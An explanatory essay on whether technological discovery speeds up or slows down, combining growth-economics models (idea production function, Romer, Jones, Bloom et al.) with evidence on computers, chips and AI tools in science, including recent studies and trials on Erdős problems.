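# Will the rate of technological discovery stay constant? How tools speed the search for new ideas, and what makes discoveries rarer

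## What a constant rate of discovery means

The rate of technological discovery is the pace at which people find or invent things new to the world, such as a drug, an alloy or a denser computer chip. Economists care about it because technology raises workers' productivity far more than adding machines and buildings does. In the 1950s, Robert Solow attributed 87.5 per cent of the rise in US output per worker between 1909 and 1949 to technical improvement, according to *Draft for comment*, an essay on the history of growth theory. AI forecasters care about it because AI systems could take over much of the work of research.

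One argument about the future of this rate is that it will rise, because each discovery gives later researchers new tools and knowledge that help them make the next one sooner. The opposing argument is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, which leaves the harder ones; the AI researcher François Chollet concluded in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that exponentially growing resources produce only linear progress.

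### Search speed and discovery density

Both arguments fit into one identity:

**discoveries per year = possibilities examined per year × discovery density**

A possibility is anything a researcher could try, such as a compound to screen or a circuit layout to test. Discovery density is the average number of discoveries per possibility not yet examined. Search speed is the number of possibilities researchers examine in a given period. It depends on search effort, which is the researchers, money, experiments or computing used in the search, and on the efficiency of the tools. A laboratory that buys a robot to handle its samples may double its search speed without hiring anyone.

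The identity is true by definition, but a forecaster who uses it must say which quantity will change. It counts every discovery equally, regardless of its value.

Suppose a field runs 100 trials a year and makes one find per 100 trials. Its search effort doubles at the end of each decade, while its tools stay the same. The number of finds each year then depends only on their density.

| Decade | Trials per year | Finds per year if density stays steady | Finds per year if density halves each decade | Finds per year if density falls to a quarter each decade |
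|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 200 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 400 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 800 | 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 16 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Total over 50 years | 31,000 | 310 | 50 | 19.4 |

Where density halves each decade, a find in the fifth decade takes sixteen times as many trials as one in the first, but an observer who saw only the list of finds would notice no change. Where density falls to a quarter each decade, a field with sixteen times its original resources makes one find every sixteen years, and its total never reaches 20, however long its resources keep doubling.

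Output therefore stays steady only if search speed grows exactly as fast as density falls, here about 7 per cent a year. That growth can come from better tools or more staff. If the field kept the same staff and its tools doubled in efficiency every decade, the numbers in the table would not change.

The example simplifies by making density fall as time passes. In the thinning argument, density falls because people make discoveries, so it would fall more slowly in a field where discovery slowed down.

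### Per year, per researcher, or in per cent

A "constant rate" of discovery can mean different things. It can mean the same number of discoveries every year, as in the column where density halves. It can mean the same number per researcher, so that total output rises with the number of researchers, as in the column where density stays steady. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) starts from a model of this second kind, in which scientific ideas arrive at a rate equal to the number of scientists multiplied by a constant discovery rate. A constant rate can also mean that a technology improves by the same percentage every year, which describes the level of the technology rather than the number of discoveries.

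Whether progress in computer chips counts as constant depends on the unit used to measure it. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years. The underlying series uses the highest count of each year, according to Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2026). In the table below, the values between those two dates come from a smooth curve with that doubling time, not from actual chips.

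| Year | Transistors per chip | Added over the decade | Doublings since 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 2,308 | | 0 |
| 1981 | 70,000 | 67,000 | 4.9 |
| 1991 | 2.1 million | 2.0 million | 9.8 |
| 2001 | 64 million | 62 million | 14.8 |
| 2011 | 1.9 billion | 1.9 billion | 19.7 |
| 2021 | 58.2 billion | 56 billion | 24.6 |

The number of transistors on a chip has grown exponentially, and the last decade added more than 800,000 times as many as the first. That is a steady rate of just under five doublings per decade, so progress is linear if we count doublings instead of transistors, and both descriptions are correct. If each doubling gives chip users the same extra benefit, the benefit has also grown linearly, but we can't tell from the transistor count whether it has.

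Most of the economic literature measures discovery in percentages. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines an idea as anything that improves a technology by a fixed percentage, so a steady flow of ideas produces steady exponential growth. They admit that this definition is convenient and that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

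Michael Webb, one of the four authors, gave another reason for the choice, a physical one, at a conference that Scott Alexander described in Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?*. A new material that allows 5 per cent more transistors on a chip does so whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. A discovery of a given kind therefore improves the technology by a given percentage.

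Research productivity is progress per unit of search effort. Bloom and colleagues measure it by dividing a technology's annual percentage growth by the effective number of researchers, which they calculate as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* gives a simple example in which thirty researchers each have one idea a year and each idea improves output by 0.1 per cent, so output grows 3 per cent a year. If it later takes sixty researchers to achieve the same growth, research productivity has halved.

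An obvious objection to this measure is that it compares a percentage growth rate with a number of researchers. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, asked why that comparison should be the benchmark. Alexander wondered whether productivity would look constant if the measure compared like with like, either the number of transistors with the number of researchers or the growth rate of one with the growth rate of the other.

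For transistors against researchers the answer is no. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. At the doubling time above, the transistor count rose more than two-million-fold over the same years. The number of transistors added per researcher therefore went up more than 100,000 times, while the percentage growth per researcher fell to an eighteenth. The same history yields a spectacular rise or a steep fall, depending on the unit. Alexander's other comparison does give something steady, since the chips improved by about 35 per cent a year and the research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year throughout. (The 35 per cent is a continuously compounded rate; from one year to the next the count rises by about 41 per cent.)

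Alexander and The Roots of Progress disagree about what rate of progress to expect. Alexander argues that constant progress from exponentially growing inputs should be the null hypothesis. He points out that if US economic growth had kept pace with the number of researchers since 1930, it would have gone from 2 per cent a year to about 50 per cent. The Roots of Progress accepts his point that discoveries get harder but takes exponential growth as the baseline, arguing that an economy that reinvests a fixed share of its output in research will supply the exponentially growing inputs by itself. This works for money and equipment, but it works for researchers only as long as the population keeps growing or a larger share of it goes into research. The essay concedes that slowing population growth is a worry.

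### The idea production function

Economists put these relations into a single equation, the idea production function:

**growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)**

Here *A* is the level of the technology, such as transistors per chip or, for a whole economy, total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital). *S* is search effort and α is a constant that sets the scale, but the argument depends on the two exponents.

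The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional researchers contribute when they work at the same time as others. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. With λ = 0.75, doubling the number produces only 1.7 times the growth, and a hundred times as many researchers produce about 32 times the growth. The usual name for this loss is "stepping on toes", because researchers working in parallel tend to duplicate one another's results. Economists have not settled on a value for λ, and Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 for their main results.

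The exponent β (beta) measures how much growth slows as technology advances. Each doubling of the technology level, *A*, divides the growth rate from a given research effort by 2^β. If β is 1, a technology twice as advanced grows half as fast in percentage terms with the same researchers. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call this the "fishing out" effect in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

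Hold search effort fixed, and the different kinds of constancy turn out to be different values of β:

- With β = 0, the technology improves by the same percentage every year, so *A* grows exponentially.
- With β = 1, it improves by the same absolute amount every year, so *A* grows linearly.
- With β = 2, even the absolute gains shrink, and *A* grows roughly as the square root of time.
- With β below zero, the percentage itself rises from year to year.

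Paul Romer's growth model of 1990 is the case β = 0 and λ = 1. Romer used a version of the compounding argument, reasoning that an engineer today gets more done than an equally schooled engineer of a century ago because today's engineer can draw on all the design problems solved since then. He chose the exact form largely for mathematical convenience, and said that whether research opportunities were dwindling was an empirical question. Charles Jones examined that question in 1995. The number of scientists and engineers in US research and development had grown from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, but economic growth had not increased anywhere near fivefold. Jones therefore let the exponents vary, which gives the equation above.

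β does not map neatly onto the identity of search speed and density. Better tools make a given effort go further as *A* rises, which lowers β, while the thinning of discoveries raises it. An estimate of β measures only the net effect, not the size of either effect. A field with excellent new tools and rapidly thinning discoveries could have the same β as a field where neither changes much.

What the equation does supply is the condition for steady growth when search effort is itself growing. For the growth rate of *A* to stay constant, the gain from more effort has to cancel the drag from a higher level of technology. That happens when

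**growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S**

The ratio λ/β is called returns to research, or *r*. It is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. For chips, dividing the technology's growth rate of 35 per cent by research input's 7 per cent gives an *r* of about 5, so Alexander's comparison of growth rates is in effect an estimate of *r*. *r* can stay steady while research productivity falls, which is why people can look at the same chips and disagree about whether anything is going wrong.

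The choice of unit also matters here, because the number of doublings would follow a different equation from the number of transistors. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) suggest expressing *A* in a unit for which exponentially growing inputs should eventually lead to exponential growth. By this rule, *A* should be the number of transistors rather than the number of doublings. For the chess program Stockfish, they track how much less computing it needs to reach a given standard of play.

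Forecasts of AI-driven progress depend on these exponents because AI could raise *S* far faster than adding human researchers could. With β = 0 and λ = 1, ten times the research effort would produce a century of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead use the estimates for the US economy, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, and find that the same progress would require effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade. Effort would have to jump 21.5-fold at the start to make up for duplication, then grow 40 per cent a year to offset the fishing out.

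They still expect a century of technological progress within a decade, since even their conservative scenario has research effort growing ten-million-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers. That scenario assumes that AI thinking can fully replace human research labour, though they acknowledge that the need for physical experiments and equipment would slow progress. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers the possibility that returns to research are too poor for explosive economic growth. On existing US estimates, growth would fail to explode only if doubling all the other inputs to production also raised output by no more than about 60 per cent.

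## How earlier tools speed the search for later ones

The argument that discovery will speed up starts from the help researchers get from earlier discoveries. It has three premises:

1. Some discoveries become tools for research, such as microscopes and computers.
2. These tools raise search speed, so the same search effort covers more possibilities each year.
3. Discovery density does not fall as discoveries accumulate.

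If all three premises hold, each discovery shortens the wait for the next one, so discovery accelerates. History supports the first two well. The argument depends just as much on the third, but there is far less evidence for it.

The best-known version of this argument is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001). He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which the methods that emerge at one stage help to create the next. Engineers build each generation of technology with the tools of the previous one, so the pace keeps rising. Kurzweil adds a second feedback, in which people put more resources into improving a technology once it becomes more cost-effective, and the growth rate itself then grows.

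Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. At that pace, he wrote, the world would see a century of progress (at the 2001 rate) in 25 years, and about 20,000 years of progress over the twenty-first century. Both figures follow if progress runs for all of each decade at the speed it should reach only at the decade's end. Ten years at double the 2001 rate, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to 100 years of progress. If the rate rises smoothly instead, 25 years bring about 67 years of progress and the century about 14,800. Kurzweil also thought the doubling time was shrinking, which would raise these totals.

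Kurzweil's unit is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. He counts "paradigm shifts", meaning fundamental changes of approach, and his examples of technological steps run from the wheel to the World Wide Web. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which inventions one lists.

### The mathematics of compounding

Let *n* be the number of discoveries to date, each counted equally. Suppose that search speed is proportional to *n*, at *s·n* possibilities a year, and that discovery density stays at *d*. Multiplying speed by density gives the number of discoveries per year:

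**dn/dt = s·n × d = k·n**

Here *k* = *s·d* is a constant. The solution is *n* = *n₀*·e^(*kt*), where *n₀* is the number of discoveries at the start, so the total doubles every 0.69/*k* years. A *k* of 0.07 gives roughly the doubling per decade that Kurzweil had in mind.

Proportionality is a strong assumption. It means that a field with 200 discoveries behind it searches exactly twice as fast as it did with 100. A more general version lets search speed depend on a power of *n*:

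**dn/dt = k·n^p**

For any *p* other than 1, the solution is *n*^(1−*p*) = *n₀*^(1−*p*) + (1−*p*)·*k·t*. If *p* is below 1, the total *n* grows as a power of time, more slowly than any exponential. If *p* is above 1, the right-hand side falls to zero at a finite time, when *n* becomes infinite.

The table shows a field that starts with 100 discoveries and initially makes 7 a year. Only the exponent differs between columns.

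| Year | p = 0 (tools give no help) | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 170 | 182 | 201 | 333 |
| 14 | 198 | 222 | 266 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 240 | 289 | 406 | infinite since year 14.3 |
| 50 | 450 | 756 | 3,300 | |
| 100 | 800 | 2,025 | 110,000 | |

With *p* = ½, the field makes more than 30 discoveries a year by year 100, over four times its original rate, but its percentage growth has fallen from 7 per cent to 1.6 per cent. So tools can keep raising the number of discoveries per year forever without producing exponential growth. No field can make infinitely many discoveries in 14 years, so a model with *p* above 1 must break down before then, for example because experiments cannot run any faster.

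The tool factor, *a*, describes the same help one discovery at a time. Each discovery multiplies search speed by *a*, so *a* = 1 means no help. If *a* stayed at 1.1 and density held steady, each wait would be the previous one divided by 1.1. A field that took a year to make its first discovery would then make infinitely many within 11 years. Exponential growth needs much less help. When search speed is proportional to *n*, the hundredth discovery adds about 1 per cent to it and the thousandth about 0.1 per cent, so *a* falls towards 1 as the field matures.

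Paul Romer's 1990 growth model is the economists' version of this idea, and it is the case β = 0 in the idea production function. Romer's *A* is the stock of designs for new capital goods, and the number of new designs each year is a constant times the number of researchers times *A*. If the number of researchers is fixed, this is the equation dn/dt = kn, with *A* in place of *n*. Romer multiplied by *A* because designs are nonrival, meaning that any number of engineers can use a design at once without using it up, so every researcher works with the whole stock.

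The exponent on *A* in Romer's model is exactly 1. As the table shows, if it were slightly lower, the growth rate from a fixed research staff would fall toward zero, and if it were slightly higher, the growth rate would rise without limit. The model also implies that doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate, but Charles Jones's US figures contradict this.

### Tools that make tools

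Machine tools are the oldest clear case. They cut metal to shape, as lathes and boring mills do, and manufacturers use existing ones to make the parts of new ones. In 1776 the manufacturer Matthew Boulton reported that the ironmaster John Wilkinson had bored a steam-engine cylinder 50 inches across with an error no greater than the thickness of an old shilling. A better boring mill made James Watt's improved engine possible, because the engine needed a cylinder that accurate to hold its steam. One of the first engines that Boulton and Watt sold went to Wilkinson's own ironworks, where it helped to produce more iron by blowing air into a blast furnace.

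Computers are the example with the best data. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), a collection of short statements by scientists and other thinkers, Kurzweil points out that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, they used computer workstations that filled in many details of the next generation's design, and automated factories built the machines.

In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. This measure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The growth rate had tripled, as one would expect if better computers help engineers improve computers.

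The tripling looks small compared with the improvement in the tools. At Kurzweil's doubling times, computing per dollar rose by a factor of more than two million between 1910 and 1966 alone. If engineers' search speed had risen in proportion to computing power, and all else had stayed the same, the growth rate would have risen by a similar factor. Evidently, most of the work of building better computers did not speed up as computers did, or improvements became much harder to find, or both.

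The history of chips since 1971 supports the same conclusion. Engineers' design computers became vastly more powerful over that period, and research effort grew, as Bloom and colleagues measured, yet chips improved no faster in percentage terms. We can't tell from this record how slow progress would have been without the computers. But it does show that a tool can help its makers build a better tool, generation after generation, without speeding up percentage growth.

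### Where steady density enters

In the equation dn/dt = kn, the constant *k* includes density, so it stays constant only if density does. If density instead falls in inverse proportion to the number of discoveries, each doubling of *n* doubles search speed but halves density, and the field makes the same number of discoveries every year. The first two premises are still true, but the conclusion is false. Discovery accelerates only if tools increase search speed faster than density falls.

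Romer assumed steady density in his model, but Kurzweil argued for it. He accepts that any one method runs out, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. But he argues that when a method exhausts its potential, a paradigm shift replaces it with another, and exponential growth continues. Density can fall within each method as long as a new method with plenty left to find always turns up in time.

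Kurzweil's main evidence is again computing. He counts integrated circuits as the fifth paradigm, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and performance per dollar kept rising through every change. The pattern is real, and it answers a naive objection that growth must stop when today's technique reaches its limit.

Kurzweil's chart of computer performance by year does not establish that the density of discoveries is steady. If people put more resources into a technology as it improves, as in Kurzweil's second feedback, output can keep growing while each unit of search finds less and less. The chart does not show how many engineers the improvement took. It also covers only one technology, which Kurzweil picked because of its record. Measuring how often a successor arrives when a method runs out would require a list that includes technologies for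 which none arrived.

### AI that ranks candidates before testing

AI, the newest general tool for research, may raise the speed of the search (how many possibilities researchers examine in a year), raise its yield (the number of discoveries per possibility tested), or change its breadth (the range of subjects researchers look into). Yield bears directly on the steady-density premise. Breadth also matters to the premise, because researchers who crowd into one area duplicate one another's work and use up the discoveries available there.

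Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, describe how AI could raise yield. In their model a design either includes or leaves out each of *N* elements, so there are 2^*N* possible designs, more than a billion when *N* is 30. A predictive model gives every design a probability of success. This model can be a scientist's theory, intuition or an AI system. The researcher ranks the designs by probability and tests them from the top, paying a cost *c* for each test against a payoff of 1 for a success. The search ends with the first success, or when the next design's probability falls below *c*. If *h*(*z*) is the probability that the design at rank *z* works, the chance that *Z* tests find something is

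**1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(Z))**

Better predictions move the designs that work towards the top of the list. Agrawal and colleagues describe the conditions under which this makes success more likely, shortens the search and raises expected profit.

Suppose that about ten of 1,000 compounds work, and that each test costs 2 per cent of the payoff from a success. Without any prediction, each compound has a 1 per cent chance of working, so the expected return on a test is only half its cost and nobody would begin. If an AI system picks out fifty compounds that each have a 10 per cent chance, testing them becomes profitable, and the first success comes after about ten tests on average instead of about a hundred.

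The AI system adds no working compounds. About five of the ten were in its top fifty, so a researcher who tested all fifty would be left with 950 compounds, of which about five work. That is roughly 0.5 per cent, half the original share. Good ranking leads to earlier discoveries but leaves a smaller share of working compounds among the rest, unless the predictions improve again or new elements enlarge the design space. Agrawal and colleagues model a fixed design space because they think this fits the current uses of AI in discovery better than a model in which AI combines ideas freely.

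Agrawal and colleagues also expect testing to become the bottleneck. A laboratory that can rank a billion molecules overnight but test only ten a week gains little from ranking them faster. It can test many candidates in parallel, which saves time but includes tests that an early success would have made unnecessary. Or it can invest in faster tests and run them one after another, stopping when it finds what it wants. They find that faster tests help one-at-a-time testing more than parallel testing, and they connect this with government funding for "self-driving labs", where a robot tests the AI system's hypothesis and the result informs the next hypothesis.

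In July 2021, researchers gained access almost at once to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the rate at which laboratories determine structures experimentally has hardly changed since. Researchers seem to use the predictions to help with experiments rather than replace them.

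AlphaFold had a larger effect on the breadth of research. Basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that already had one, so scientists moved towards less-studied proteins. Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early-stage drug development has shifted towards them too. It is therefore still unknown whether research on these proteins will be as fruitful as research on the others.

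### AI's effect on scientists' output

The largest study of AI in science, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), finds the opposite effect on breadth. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI methods, and checked its classifications against those of human experts. It found 310,957 such papers, or 0.75 per cent. Most of the period predates ChatGPT, so the tools include older machine-learning methods as well as language models.

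Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Their teams had 1.33 fewer scientists on average, so longer author lists do not explain the extra papers. Part of the gap could arise because ambitious researchers adopt AI sooner. Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers looked alike and still found the advantage, but this cannot rule out differences in drive or funding that do not show up in early publications.

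The factor of three is closest to a measure of speed, but it measures how fast researchers produce papers, and a paper may contain an important discovery, a small one or none.

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used software that places each paper at a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers, and AI papers covered a smaller region in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

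Hao and colleagues summarise this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. The 4.63 per cent figure is the difference in range between papers that use AI and papers that don't. Science as a whole has not lost that share of its topics since AI arrived, and AI papers are too small a share of the total to have caused such a loss. The result suggests that if most research came to resemble today's AI-assisted research, which concentrates where data are plentiful, discovery might speed up in those areas while others were left unsearched.

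Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider literature in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* and found a similar split. AI has raised the volume of publications. One analysis they cite, of 2.1 million preprints, found an increase of between 24 and 89 per cent per researcher, depending on the researcher's field and background. They judge the evidence on novelty and breakthroughs ambiguous or negative. However, several of the studies they cite for the lack of breakthroughs appeared between 2011 and 2023, too early to provide much evidence about generative AI.

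AI agents can now propose research ideas on their own, which allows a more controlled comparison. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave small sets of related papers to five agent frameworks, each run on five language models, and instructed them to propose novel research ideas. The researchers collected 219,655 ideas across 155 research areas. All but the simplest framework could also search a database for more papers, but only for those available when the starting papers came out.

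Tang and Yang measured how far apart the ideas were in meaning, on a scale where 0 means identical direction. Ideas from the same research area were 0.554 apart on average, 7.5 per cent less than the 0.599 for papers by human researchers. The pattern held in all of the 12 fields except mathematics. The ideas also stayed closer to the papers that the agents started from, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited the same starting papers.

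These results measure the breadth of the ideas, since nobody carried out the research to see which ones worked. The comparison is also somewhat uneven because it sets raw proposals against finished papers, whose authors have had months to depart from their first idea. The agent's design mattered a good deal. Ideas from Agent Laboratory, in which several AI agents with different roles discuss a proposal, were at a distance of 0.382 from the starting papers, compared with 0.265 for a single request to a language model. But Agent Laboratory's ideas were also the most alike within each research area, so pushing agents away from the literature did not make their ideas more varied.

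Four of the five language models were small open models. The fifth and most capable, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest range of ideas. One model is too few to establish a trend, but this result doesn't support the idea that greater capability alone leads models to produce a wider range of ideas.

### A trial on open mathematics problems

Yield is easiest to measure in mathematics, because software can check a proof. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a trial, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, based on problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. In August, 652 of these problems were still open. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, picked 68 conjectures from them that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of the 68 would have merited a paper in a high-level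 journal.

Five AI models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of 300 dollars and 72 hours. They had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. Companies had earlier announced AI successes in mathematics without saying how many problems their systems had failed on, a weakness that the fixed list and budget address.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. The cost works out to about $10,000 per solution. This measures yield for a given budget, and it is probably an underestimate, because a model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean.

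Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, varying the set-up and allowing larger budgets. These attempts brought the total to 5 of the 68 problems, at a cost of more than 220,000 dollars, or about 44,000 dollars per problem solved. Some of that paid for repeat solutions, since Astra solved one of the original two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four. Even so, 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems produced no solutions. With the same model, more searching solved more problems, but the cost per solution rose.

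A better model raised the yield again. In January 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed a success rate of one to two per cent, mostly on the easier ones. By August, Astra had a slightly higher success rate on a list of the hardest. The two rates come from different problems and budgets, but GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, scored zero on the same test as Astra. So the yield fell as one tool worked through the list and rose when a better tool replaced it, a small example of how discoveries become rarer while better tools make them easier to find.

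More solutions have followed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had developed the proof with the company's Claude model. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reported that members of the Lean community certified it the next day.

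These results make it hard to argue that AI can solve only the easy and neglected problems. They are weaker evidence on yield than Epoch's trial, because they list only solutions, which Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator". Calculating the yield would also require data on the failed attempts and the computing they used.

The trial did not test breadth, because Bloom chose the questions in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that they tested the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that in much of research mathematics finding the right question is the harder part.

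## When each discovery makes the next one harder

In *The Singularity is not coming*, François Chollet disputes the idea that a machine able to improve itself would set off runaway progress. He accepts that discoveries become tools that speed up later research, but he rejects the assumption that discoveries stay equally common among the ideas left to search. In his view, each major discovery multiplies the effort needed for the next one.

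Chollet first argues that scientific progress has not sped up in step with the resources put into it. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew roughly tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Computers became about a million times faster between 1960 and 2012. Yet he judges that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, and perhaps slightly less. He also says that most of the best algorithms of 2012 dated from the 1960s and 1970s. He rejects patent counts as a measure of progress because they track how many people work in a field, not how far it advances.

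These are one scientist's impressions. Chollet tells readers that he had no time to gather data, and he supports the idea of exponentially growing difficulty with a small simulation instead. (A note he added later cites a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as supporting data.)

Chollet concludes that growing resources and better tools cancel out the growing difficulty of discovery, which leaves linear progress. Progress can be linear without an exact cancellation, which would be a remarkable coincidence in field after field.

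### The thinning equation

Let ρ₀ be the discovery density at the start, and suppose that each discovery cuts the density to a fraction *q* of its former value. This fraction is the thinning factor. After *n* discoveries, the density is ρ₀·*q*^*n*. Let *S* be search effort, measured as the number of possibilities it would cover in a year with the original tools. If the tools stay the same, the number of discoveries per year is

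**dn/dt = S · ρ₀ · q^n**

To solve this, divide both sides by *q*^*n* and integrate. The result is

**n = ln(1 + b·ρ₀·E) / b, where b = ln(1/q)**

Here *E* is the total effort spent to date. Because *E* appears only inside a logarithm, each doubling of total effort eventually yields the same number of discoveries (one, if *q* = ½). Economists call this logarithmic returns. If effort per year is constant, *E* grows in proportion to time, so *n* grows only as the logarithm of time.

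Now let effort grow exponentially, as *S* = *S*₀·e^(*gt*). Total effort soon grows exponentially too, and the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. The number of discoveries per year settles at

**g / ln(1/q)**

If *q* is ½ and effort doubles every decade, then *g* is ln 2 divided by ten years and ln(1/*q*) is ln 2, so the pace is one discovery a decade. The table shows the total number of discoveries in a field that starts at this pace.

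| Year | Constant effort | Effort doubles every ten years | Effort doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 5 | 9 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 10 | 19 |
| 200 | 3.9 | 20 | 39 |

The pace is steady because it corrects itself. If a field makes discoveries unusually fast, density falls faster and the field slows down. If it makes few, density falls more slowly while effort keeps growing, so the field speeds up.

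For the same reason, a one-off increase in effort speeds up discovery only temporarily. Suppose the number of researchers in the middle column's field jumps tenfold, then keeps doubling every decade. Discoveries come ten times as fast at first, but the pace eventually returns to one a decade. In the long run, the field gains only 3.3 extra discoveries, or 33 years' worth. If effort stops growing, the pace halves within 15 years. Chollet predicted this kind of slowdown for science as its resources grow more slowly.

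In a later interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet suggested that progress is also linear because resources adjust to keep it that way. Researchers expect linear progress, and if investment drops, easier discoveries become available and someone makes them. But when investment drops, density only falls more slowly and doesn't recover, so discoveries don't become easier. The expectation of linear progress might still help explain why societies keep raising the effort.

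### Tools against thinning

Suppose now that each discovery also multiplies search speed by the tool factor, *a*. The equation becomes

**dn/dt = S · ρ₀ · (a·q)^n**

With constant effort, the product *a·q* determines whether discovery speeds up, slows down or keeps a steady pace. If it equals 1, tools make up for thinning and the pace is steady. If it is below 1, each wait is longer than the one before. If it is above 1, each wait is shorter, and the model produces infinitely many discoveries in a finite time. The table shows how long each discovery takes if *q* is ½ and the first takes ten years.

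| Discovery | a = 1.8 (a·q = 0.9) | a = 2 (a·q = 1) | a = 2.2 (a·q = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10th | 26 years | 10 years | 4.2 years |
| 50th | about 1,750 years | 10 years | 34 days |

All the waits in the last column add up to 110 years. A modest difference in how much each discovery helps therefore determines whether discovery nearly stagnates or explodes, and we can't tell which to expect just from the fact that science builds on its own results. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI systems building better AI systems, whether progress then explodes, merely speeds up or fizzles out.

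Tools can raise the pace of discovery even when they don't fully offset thinning. If effort grows at the rate *g* and *a·q* is below 1, the pace settles at *g*/ln(1/(*a·q*)). In the example with *q* = ½ and effort doubling every decade, a tool factor of 1.41 raises the pace from one discovery a decade to two. Both paces are constant, so Chollet's linear progress is compatible with very useful tools.

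It is less clear that *a* can stay constant. If search speed is only proportional to the number of past discoveries, *a* falls towards 1 and any thinning eventually slows the pace of discovery. With *q* = 0.99, the pace rises until about the hundredth discovery, then falls; with *q* = 0.9, it peaks before the tenth. A young field could therefore speed up for decades before it slows down.

Aaron, a machine-learning theorist, posted a toy model of this question on the forum LessWrong. In his model, an AI system does research at a speed equal to its intelligence, and its intelligence depends on the research it has accumulated. If intelligence is proportional to research, it grows exponentially. If intelligence rises only as the logarithm of research, it is still below 17 after a million time steps. The logarithmic case is the thinning equation with *q* = 1/e (about 0.37) and search speed proportional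 to *n*.

A commenter objected that a clever trick is more likely to raise efficiency by a percentage, such as 10 per cent, than by a fixed amount. Aaron agreed that percentage gains would make the stronger feedback more plausible. A central question in the disagreement over self-improvement is therefore whether later discoveries keep multiplying research speed or only add to it.

### Linear discovery and exponential technology

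The thinning equation is the idea production function in different units. Recall that economists write the growth rate of a technology as α·*S*^λ·*A*^(−β). Set λ to 1, and count one discovery each time the technology level *A* rises by a factor of e, about 2.72. Then *n* = ln *A*, the growth rate of *A* equals dn/dt, and *A*^(−β) equals e^(−β*n*). Substituting these gives

**dn/dt = α · S · (e^(−β))^n**

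This is the thinning equation, with α as the starting density and *q* = e^(−β) if tools don't improve. If they do, β also reflects their help, and e^(−β) stands for *a·q*. Romer assumes that β is zero, which means *a·q* is exactly 1. The product is below 1 if β is positive and above 1 if β is negative.

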